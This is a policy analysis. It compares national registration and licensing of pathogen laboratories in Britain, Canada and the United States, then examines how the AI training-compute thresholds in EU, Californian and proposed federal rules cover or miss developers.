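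## Countries that license every laboratory, and proposals to change US law

In Britain and Canada, a laboratory has to deal with a national regulator before it works with almost any microbe that causes human disease, whoever funds the work. A private company studying an unlisted BSL-3 agent would be on record in either country, whereas in the United States no authority has to know about it. The gap in American oversight is therefore avoidable, though British experience suggests that closing it would not stop accidents or even produce an exact count of laboratories.

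### British notifications

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, also oversees laboratory work with pathogens. British law sorts microbes into four hazard groups, from Group 1, which is unlikely to cause disease, to Group 4, which causes severe disease and usually has no treatment. The group numbers roughly match the biosafety levels.

Under *The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002* (2002), an employer must notify HSE in writing at least 20 working days before it first uses a Group 2, 3 or 4 microbe at a site, and cannot start until HSE acknowledges the notice. As in the United States, the duty depends on which microbe is used, but these three groups cover practically every microbe that causes disease in people. In Leeds, the firm growing the Central European subtype of tick-borne encephalitis virus would have to notify HSE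 even if it had never taken public money.

The guidance notes for HSE's notification form, *CBA1*, require a new notification for later work with each agent on a further list and for any shipment of a Group 4 agent. In practice, according to the University of Glasgow's *Notification and Licensing of Work with Biological Agents and Hazards*, researchers must notify HSE individually of all work with Group 3 and 4 agents and with three Group 2 bacteria, including the one that causes diphtheria. They must also send HSE their risk assessment.

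HSE's reply is an acknowledgement under the regulations, though Glasgow calls it "consent". The system is formally one of notification, but it works much like licensing because the laboratory has to wait for the reply, and HSE can ask for changes to the risk assessment before giving it.

Genetically modified microbes come under separate rules, with four classes of risk. Class 2 work can start once HSE acknowledges the notice, usually after 14 days, according to St George's, University of London (2019). Class 3 work needs HSE's formal consent, which usually takes 45 days. A laboratory that has notified HSE under these rules does not have to notify it again under the general rules. Work with some animal diseases, such as foot-and-mouth, needs a full licence.

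Since the duty to notify depends on using a microbe, an empty BSL-3 suite does not trigger it. A British version of the Richmond laboratory, with its harmless stand-ins, could also avoid the duty. HSE partly makes up for this with a strategy for its inspectors to intervene while a high-containment laboratory is being built or substantially refurbished. The strategy is mainly for the highest containment level, though many of its principles also apply to the level below.

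### What the British records contain

In March 1991 a member of Parliament asked how many laboratories were registered at the highest containment level, and the minister replied that 18 centres had notified HSE (Hansard, 1991). In 2007, by contrast, 12 US departments and agencies told GAO that they did not know how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

HSE told a 2007–08 UK parliamentary inquiry that it knew, at a minimum, which organisations worked with biological agents, how many sites each had and where, and what kinds of work each could do (*Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Written Evidence*). A table for December 2007 in the National Academies' *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012) lists ten sites with BSL-4 laboratories: five government, three research council and two private,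 one of which later dropped off the list. Five of the government and research council sites could handle human pathogens at BSL-4, but only four were doing so.

HSE told the committee that some information was difficult to capture because organisations could notify it under either of two sets of regulations. Notices also describe sites and activities rather than rooms, so they do not settle what counts as one laboratory. This may be one reason why Peters, who put the number of British BSL-3 laboratories at about 600, also found lower estimates.

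In December 2014 the *Guardian* used HSE reports to show that high-security laboratories had reported more than 100 accidents or near misses in five years, according to HSM's *100+ accidents in five years at high security labs*. HSE had investigated more than 70 of them, at government, university and hospital laboratories. Richard Ebright, an American biosafety specialist who reviewed the reports for the newspaper, blamed failures of procedure, infrastructure, training and safety culture.

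A hundred reports in five years is about 20 a year, or one for every 30 laboratories if they came from around 600. This is a rough estimate, because the newspaper may have covered a narrower group of laboratories. Nobody could make even a rough estimate for unregistered American laboratories, because the numbers of reports and laboratories are both missing.

As at Pirbright, all of these accidents happened at laboratories that the regulator already knew about.

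### Canadian licences

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act became law in 2009, and its licensing system took effect in December 2015. Anyone who wants to possess, grow, store or transfer a microbe in Risk Group 2, 3 or 4, or certain toxins, needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada. Risk groups are much the same as Britain's hazard groups. The Act applies equally to companies, universities and hospitals, however they are funded.

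In Canada, a licence holder must appoint a biological safety officer, admit the agency's inspectors and report exposures. Staff who work with the agents that pose the greatest security risk also need a security clearance, much as in the US select agent program. Unlike the US, Canada also requires a basic licence for nearly all other laboratories.

The main exemption is for microbes in their natural state. A clinic that takes blood from an infected patient does not need a licence, but a laboratory that grows the microbe from that blood does. This exempts most doctors' surgeries but not the laboratories that handle large quantities of live pathogen.

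About 1,000 licences have been in force in recent years. This is not a count of high-containment laboratories, because one licence can cover many rooms and many holders work only with Risk Group 2 agents. The agency also publishes a yearly analysis of reported exposures, of which there are usually several dozen. These reports come from laboratories working with any microbe in the three risk groups, whereas the American program receives reports only of exposures to listed agents.

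### GAO's comparison of ten G20 members

GAO's February 2026 report on biosafety compared the laws, regulations and guidelines of ten G20 members with American ones. GAO took ten components of good practice, such as risk assessment, staff training and inventory management, from the US biosafety manual and checked whether each member's documents contained comparable language for all biological agents.

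| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The United Kingdom fell short on biosecurity programs and inventory management because GAO found no comparable national documents on either. Japan's result looks poor because GAO left out the general biosafety documents it found there, which apply only to genetically modified organisms. Japanese officials said that research institutes generally take these documents into account for other microbes too.

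GAO also looked at nine sets of extra precautions for the most dangerous agents and research. Canada had comparable language for seven of them, and Australia and China each had it for six. GAO noted that some governments may keep such documents secret.

The comparison covers only what the documents contain. GAO did not examine whether anyone follows or enforces them, or judge which country's approach is better. A guideline could score as well as a law, so the United States would score ten out of ten against its own manual, even though the manual is only advisory.

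The ten general components also don't include telling the government that a laboratory exists. Britain therefore gets no credit for knowing where its laboratories are, and it scores below India and Mexico. The table is useful for finding missing guidance, but it can't show which governments are unaware of some of the laboratories in their countries.

### The 2025 executive order and the policy that followed

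The US proposals matter partly because much of the work may be private. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which found that roughly a quarter of American research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. Some of that research involves select agents or needs only BSL-2, so the share that is both unlisted and high-containment is smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

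President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* on 5 May 2025. It deals mainly with "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

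The order also gave the White House science office, OSTP, 180 days to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research without federal funding, along with other private research that could have serious consequences for society. If the government lacked the necessary powers, OSTP was to send the President a legislative proposal by the same deadline, 1 November 2025. Such a strategy could have covered some private, unlisted BSL-3 work, depending on how officials defined serious consequences.

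The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which covers federally funded research, came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to a new independent review board. It also replaces lists of agents with a judgement about what an experiment could produce. Critics of lists would welcome that change. One group of researchers, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, objected that a list "assumes that we already know what to worry about".

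The policy covers some privately funded work, because a university that receives federal life sciences money must report gain-of-function experiments paid for by others. But institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. A footnote says that stopping all such research would require further legislation, and leaves privately funded work to an interagency working group. This suggests the strategy due in November 2025 was still unfinished.

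The policy would not cover the firm growing tick-borne encephalitis virus, both because the firm takes no federal money and because it isn't enhancing the virus. A university that only grows the natural virus would not have to report that work either.

Some scientists think the policy already goes too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy's broad definitions to hamper the response to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for investing in safer facilities and training instead. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* describes the original order as promising in some respects but a threat to crucial research.

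The policy is formally in force, but much of it depends on guidance from the funding agencies. NIH said in late July, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it was working with the rest of the government on implementation. Guidance for research institutions was due by 17 November 2026, but it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The order's suspension of federally funded work stays in place until the new system is ready.

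### NIH's draft biosafety policy

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the NIH Guidelines on genetic research. The policy would cover any microbe that causes human disease, modified or not, as well as toxins and prions. An institution that receives any NIH funding would have to apply it to all its laboratory research with these biohazards, including research funded by others.

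This would close one gap in the current rules, because the policy would cover a university group growing a natural, unlisted virus at BSL-3 if the university had even one NIH grant.

The draft would also improve the accident record. According to NIH's (2026) table of changes, institutions would report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4 to NIH, including potential exposures, and post the reports on a public website. They would also submit a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years. NIH would therefore have a list of institutions, but nothing in the table requires them to list their BSL-3 rooms.

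The policy would still not cover a private company with no NIH funding. NIH recognises this problem and asked how to encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily. According to NIH (2026), the campaign group Biosafety Now had already urged the agency to apply the policy to everyone and to have it written into law. NIH can't do either alone, because its authority over laboratories here comes from the conditions it attaches to its funding.

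Others wanted less central control. NIH (2026) summarised a meeting with ASM where participants raised the idea of giving institutions' own biosafety officers more power instead of requiring NIH's approval for certain experiments. That could speed up decisions, but it would leave NIH with less information about high-risk work.

NIH stopped taking comments on 19 October 2026 and has not adopted a final version. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so it can't apply before mid-2027.

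### The Senate bill on distributors

In March 2026, Senators Catherine Cortez Masto and Jim Banks introduced the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in response to the illegal laboratories in Reedley and Las Vegas. It is the only one of these proposals aimed directly at unlisted agents, and it covers microbes in Risk Group 3 or above that are not already select agents.

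Anyone who sells, lends or gives away such a microbe would have to keep an electronic logbook. Before handing it over, the distributor would check the recipient's photo identification and record their name and address, what they planned to do with the microbe and where they would keep it. Distributors would keep each entry for at least three years. The health department could audit a logbook if it had reason to suspect a violation, and a recipient who lied could face prosecution.

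If the private firm bought its virus from a culture collection, the collection would record the firm's name and address in a logbook. However, officials would see the entry only if they asked for it, so the government still would not have a list of laboratories. The bill also exempts transfers between laboratories at the same university.

The logbook has the same weakness as the 1996 law on select agents, which regulated shipments but not possession. A laboratory that already had a culture, or grew one from a patient's sample, would not appear in any logbook.

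A second part of the bill revives GAO's 2009 recommendation. The National Security Advisor would have to choose a single federal body to assess the number, location, purpose and combined risk of the country's high-containment laboratories. The definition covers any laboratory "suitable for" BSL-3 work, so it would include suites that currently operate at BSL-2. The body would also answer questions from state and local officials, who struggled to get federal help in Reedley.

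But the bill does not require any laboratory to answer the body's questions. Officials could combine the registers they already have, search publications and send surveys, as researchers have done, but they would miss many of the laboratories the researchers missed. The bill calls for a study of whether a national database is feasible, but would not create one.

The Senate referred the bill to its health committee on the day it was introduced. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

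### A single national agency

In 2022, Ryan Ritterson and colleagues called for a national agency for biorisk management, in an article that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Service's 2024 report describes a related option, in which Congress would combine existing rules and guidance in one framework that could also cover private laboratories. The report leaves open whether one department or several should run the framework.

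An agency could cover the private firm only if Congress gave it power to demand information from companies. Without that power, merging the existing offices would combine their records but would not add the laboratories missing from all of them. A new agency might have other advantages, such as independence from CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which own laboratories themselves.

Congress has not created such an agency. The Risky Research Review Act, a 2024 Senate bill, proposed a more limited board that would decide whether federal agencies could fund high-risk research. The board would have had no authority over private funding. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

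### The case against wider licensing

Opponents of new rules argue that existing ones provide adequate oversight at a reasonable cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, they warn that further requirements could raise costs for institutions and companies, discourage innovation and drive research to countries with looser rules. A company with one BSL-3 room cannot spread the cost of a biosafety office over hundreds of projects, as a large university can.

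The cost depends on what the government requires. British laboratories pay HSE no fee for a notification under the general rules, according to the University of Glasgow, and the main attachment is a risk assessment that they need anyway. Staff still have to fill in the form and answer questions. Security checks, inspections and approval of each project cost far more, so cost is a much stronger objection to extending the full select agent rules than to requiring a simple notice. A company that moved to Britain or Canada to avoid American registration would have to register there too.

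Delay is a more serious problem. Twenty working days is nearly a month, and a new disease can spread widely in that time. Hospitals need to test patients immediately, and researchers may need to start growing a virus within days of its discovery. A regulator that had to approve thousands of laboratories might also build up a backlog when those laboratories were most needed.

Britain and Canada have both made allowances for this. HSE can accept a shorter notice period and tells laboratories to phone if they need to start sooner. Canada exempts uncultured samples. The American select agent rules already let a diagnostic laboratory identify a listed agent first and report it afterwards. A new law could do the same for unlisted agents, for example by letting laboratories send the notice up to a week after work starts. A register doesn't have to cause delay, because it can operate without making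 laboratories wait for permission.

Opponents can also point out that a central list of laboratories would be useful to a thief or terrorist, especially if it named the microbes at each address. This risk is a good reason to limit what the list contains and who can see it. But the government already keeps a much more sensitive database of who holds which select agents, and the law protects it from public-records requests. The Senate bill would give its logbooks the same protection. A list of addresses and containment levels would add less risk because many of these laboratories have websites, though it would reveal some companies that now avoid publicity.

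The last objection is that inspectors would spend too much time on laboratories that pose little danger. In 2024 the select agent program carried out 196 inspections for 230 registered organisations, or roughly one each every 14 months. If the number of organisations rose to 1,000 with no increase in inspections, the average gap would be about five years. Laboratories that hold anthrax or Ebola would be inspected less often unless Congress paid for more inspectors or the program ranked sites by risk.

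### A register without licences

A notification-only register would avoid most of these problems. Each organisation with a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory would send the government its address, a contact, the number of rooms, their containment level and the risk group of the microbes in them. The organisation would update its entry every year and whenever a laboratory opened or closed. It would not need permission to start work, and nobody would routinely inspect it. The duty to register could depend on containment level, which would leave out the many Risk Group 2 laboratories that Canada licenses.

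This would probably take little staff time. As an invented example, if 2,000 organisations each spent two working days a year on their entries, they would spend 4,000 days in total, or the time of about 18 full-time employees. The government would also need staff to check entries and chase late ones.

In return, the government would have a count of laboratories, which it now lacks, and could tell whether the number was rising. Officials could find spare capacity in an epidemic and would know whom to contact about a newly discovered hazard. After a biological attack, investigators would have a list of places to check. If laboratories also had to report accidents, the register would let officials compare accident rates inside and outside the select agent program.

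A register alone would not make any laboratory safer, and officials might mistake a complete list for effective supervision. The register would also miss people who hide, as the owner of the Reedley business did. Some honest laboratories would forget to register or not know that they had to, at least in the first few years. The government could look for these laboratories by comparing the register with published papers and the customer lists of firms that test safety cabinets, and it could fine those that ignored a reminder.

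## Which AI developers current thresholds cover and which they leave out

Most lawmakers who regulate AI set their thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's heaviest duties start at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's duties start at 10^26. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above the European threshold and two were above the Californian one. No authority seems to keep a list of the developers below either threshold, but that doesn't settle whether this gap resembles the one for laboratories.

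### What training compute measures

Developers train a model on specialised chips, which run an enormous number of calculations to gradually adjust the model as it processes its training data. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

A developer can work out the total by multiplying four figures: the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the top speed of each chip, and the share of that speed in use. *Thomson* (2026), a paper about a family of mid-sized models, gives the sums for each stage of training. In one short trial, eight chips with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second ran for 900 seconds at 30 per cent of that speed, for a total of 4.86 × 10^18 FLOP.

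Training the largest model in the family took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 88,000 hours on one chip. At the same average rate, 1,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 80 days, and 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 in the same time.

The share of top speed in use is the hardest of the four figures to determine. The *Thomson* researchers based theirs on measurements and got a total 2.2 times higher than a flat assumption of 30 per cent would have given. That difference hardly matters for a model 22 times below the European threshold, but it could decide which rules apply to a model close to the threshold.

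Lawmakers like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of power, so they are hard to hide, and governments can restrict who buys the chips. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute is easy to express as a number, unlike the quality of data or algorithms. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, while a model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists.

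Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, but the relationship is loose. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and suggests adding tests of what models can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary". Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute misses some capable systems because part of a system's ability can come from how people deploy it.

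### The rules in force

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These duties began to apply in August 2025. In the lower tier, every provider in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. European Commission guidance treats 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so the largest *Thomson* model would probably be in the lower tier if its developer offered it in Europe.

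The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the Commission can also designate a smaller model for the same tier. Neither tier depends on the company's revenue.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute from later fine-tuning. These "frontier developers" must tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

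An earlier version of the bill would have covered more developers. According to the California State Assembly, legislators responded to opposition by raising the revenue test from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, and its amended version uses similar compute and revenue tests. Illinois has a comparable measure, SB 315. The three overlap heavily. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections as common elements.

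None of these laws sets up a licensing system, so a developer does not need permission to train or release a model in the EU, California or New York. The state laws mainly require disclosure, although a large developer that publishes a framework must follow it. The EU's upper tier is the most demanding of these rules because it requires both notification and risk reduction.

An order from the Biden administration required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2026 Trump signed an order setting up federal agency reviews of new frontier models. Mollenkamp describes these reviews as voluntary.

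### Whom the federal bills would cover

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Like the Senate bill on laboratories, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

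The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would divide developers above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP into three tiers. All would have to publish a report before or when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The middle tier would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The top tier would have to hire an outside evaluator to judge whether its precautions are adequate and report at least every six months.

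Under the bill, evaluators would need a licence from the Commerce Department, but developers would not. Developers in the upper two tiers would have to file a yearly statement of their addresses, owners and contacts, pay a fee, and keep the statement current for as long as they develop or run frontier models. This is registration because the statement would not need approval. The department would publish a list of the developers that had filed.

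The Commerce Secretary could, however, stop work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risks.

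Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been promoting a different bill. Politico published a draft on 16 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who said the draft translates Anthropic's existing policy framework into legislative language.

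The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The draft bill presumably covers mostly the same companies.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would make outside evaluation compulsory but let evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though better on company security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to revise part of the draft.

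The table compares the tests. The FRONTIER Act adds up money over three years, while the other rules use yearly figures.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | Over about 10^23, as a guide | No test |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25, or designated | No test |
| California, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | No test |
| California, large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million |
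| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Over 10^26 | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, middle tier | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, top tier | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion |

Two hypothetical companies show how much the choice of test matters. The first is a start-up that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, has spent $800 million on AI over three years, and has almost no revenue. It would have to publish reports in California and would be in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's framework would not cover it. The second company earns $3 billion a year from AI and has not used more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train any model. Anthropic's framework would cover it, but California's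 law and the FRONTIER Act would not. If both companies sold their models in Europe, both would be in the EU's upper tier.

The start-up would also be missing from the public list that the FRONTIER Act would create, because developers in the lowest tier would not have to register. The government would learn about the company when it released a model or reported an incident.

### How many models are above the lines

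In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, using a database of notable models from the research organisation Epoch AI.

They began with the world's total computing for AI. One source suggested that it was growing 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, for an average of about 4.1. They then assumed that 40 per cent of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent of it in 2027 and 2028.

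The researchers then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the past, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest had used about 90 per cent of the compute, and those in the next tenfold band down about 9 per cent. The researchers assumed that this pattern would continue. They also had to guess the largest model's share, and allowed anything from about 5 to 50 per cent. This guess affects the result a good deal, because a model that uses half the total leaves less for others. Finally, they filled each band with randomly chosen models until its share ran out, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times.

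The table gives the middle result for each year, with the range that contained 90 per cent of the runs in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the real counts fell within its ranges every time. This was a fairly easy test because the method used data from those years. For the end of 2024, it estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with the 24 that Epoch AI had found, but Kumar and Manning had entered the size of that year's largest model.

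Epoch AI's counts from April 2025 are a slightly better test. By then, 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP, including six released in about two months, and two models were above 10^26. The total above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025 if releases had continued at that two-month pace, or about 45 at the average pace since the start of the year. Both figures are within the forecast range. But a few months of data are weak evidence about 2028, when the top of the range is three times the bottom.

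The forecast also doesn't give the number of models the law covers. The EU's rules, for example, do not apply to a model sold only in China. A single company may have several models above a threshold, so there are fewer regulated developers than models. But the database probably misses some models, because it includes only those that are widely cited, expensive, popular, historically important or unusually good.

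If the middle forecasts are right, about 50 models will be above the European threshold but below the American ones at the end of 2026. That is roughly two-thirds of the models in the EU's upper range.

### Who lists the developers below the lines

The number of models covered rises quickly as the threshold drops below 10^25 FLOP. At the end of 2023, Epoch AI's database had four models above 10^25, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, estimates that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 in mid-2025. About 30 of those were above 10^25, which leaves roughly 20 to 70 between 10^24 and the European threshold of 10^25.

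Those figures cover only models that outsiders have noticed. Kumar and Manning call Epoch AI's database the most comprehensive public one, but warn that it is less complete for smaller models. A small company whose model few people cite or use may not appear in it. The *Thomson* developers are easy to place relative to the thresholds because they published their calculation, but a developer below the EU's upper tier does not have to publish one.

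Official lists are narrower still. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but that list leaves out the lower tier. Providers in that tier must show their documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they do not have to announce themselves. The FRONTIER Act's list would include only developers that are above 10^26 FLOP and meet its revenue and spending tests.

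Even when developers exceed the thresholds, authorities depend on what those developers tell them. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical check on whether developers report their compute accurately or disclose every large training run.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep training larger models, so more models exceed a fixed compute threshold each year. But they also keep finding better methods, so a model of a given ability needs less compute than before and can fall below the threshold.

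The second trend is a fall in the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* ÷ *r*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. For example, if an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, after three years it will take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

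A threefold fall is close to a 2024 estimate by a group at Epoch AI. The group estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The rate may well be faster now, because the estimate predates the recent surge in AI progress. The table applies this estimate to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

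| Compute needed halves every | Fall per year | Needed after three years (FLOP) | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 7 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

The EU's threshold would stop covering new models with this ability after one to four years. California's would begin to miss them almost immediately, because the ability first appears right at that threshold.

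DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is a strong model that falls below both thresholds. The treaty proposal describes it as near the state of the art in August 2025, although DeepSeek trained it with only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold and 3 per cent of California's. Bommasani and colleagues also included R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, among their examples of the most capable models in March 2025. These are informal judgements, and neither work measured how far the models were behind the leaders.

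DeepSeek-V3 is also an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones. If the lag were six months and the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an open-weight model would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to match an ability that first took 10^26. That would be below California's threshold but well above the EU's.

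Publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse. The treaty proposal acknowledges that it isn't feasible to stop people from using open-weight models that are already released. If a government lowered its threshold later, it could regulate the developer's next model, but copies of the earlier one would still be in use.

### Moving the line

A rule could tie its threshold to the largest model so far, for example by covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would make a regulator's workload much easier to plan.

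A threshold that rises with the size of the largest model works if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but works badly if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a weapon. If the largest model grew from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 10^27, and new models between those two thresholds would no longer be regulated, even though they would be no safer than before.

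Another answer is to regulate companies instead of models. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would base coverage on features of the developer, such as its total yearly spending on AI research. A large company would then stay covered even if it learned to train its models cheaply, but the rule would leave out a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on models' abilities may eventually make sense, because the compute needed for dangerous models may fall. Someone would first need to know which models to test, and then test them to find out whether the rule applied.

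The simplest remedy is to change the threshold, which the European Commission can raise or lower. Some experts whom Ansari cites want it raised to 10^26 FLOP and reviewed regularly. That would limit the number of models in the upper tier, but it would leave out more of the capable models trained with relatively little compute unless the Commission designated them individually.

California's legislature removed a provision letting the state's attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department change the bill's thresholds, but the department could only raise the compute threshold, not lower it. The bill would require the department to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and chips, which are a reason to lower that threshold because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

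## Whether AI developers below the thresholds form a similar blind spot

Several writers have used the rules for dangerous pathogens as a model for regulating AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which discusses licensing the most advanced models, cites the select agent program as a rare case where a government must approve work at the development stage. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the program in detail and concludes that it is in some respects a good precedent for AI licensing. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a precedent for a national register of AI models. A forum post, *Biosafety Regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, suggests how the criteria behind the four biosafety levels might translate to AI.

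These proposals are mainly about how to treat the AI that a rule covers. Extending the comparison to the developers that a rule leaves out is a further inference, and it depends on four premises:

1. The rule's trigger is a proxy for danger, not a measure of it.
2. Some activity that does not set off the trigger is as dangerous as activity that does.
3. Nobody else counts that activity.
4. Because nobody counts it, its risks go unmanaged.

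A blind spot exists if comparable danger exists below the regulatory threshold and no authority has to count it. The premise about proxies explains why such a gap would open, and the premise about unmanaged risk explains why it would matter. Any of these four premises could be true of laboratories but not of AI.

### A list of microbes and a number

Both triggers are proxies for danger, but they fail in different ways. The select agent list names microbes, and a microbe's identity is a good guide to its danger. Anthrax is as lethal now as it was in 2001. The list fails when a new disease appears, as with SARS, or when researchers alter a microbe. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider the second failure more serious, because the worst pandemic could come from a pathogen that nobody has engineered yet and that therefore can't be listed.

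A compute threshold automatically covers any model trained with enough compute, even one nobody has heard of. But it becomes less accurate even for abilities regulators already know about, because developers need less compute each year to produce them.

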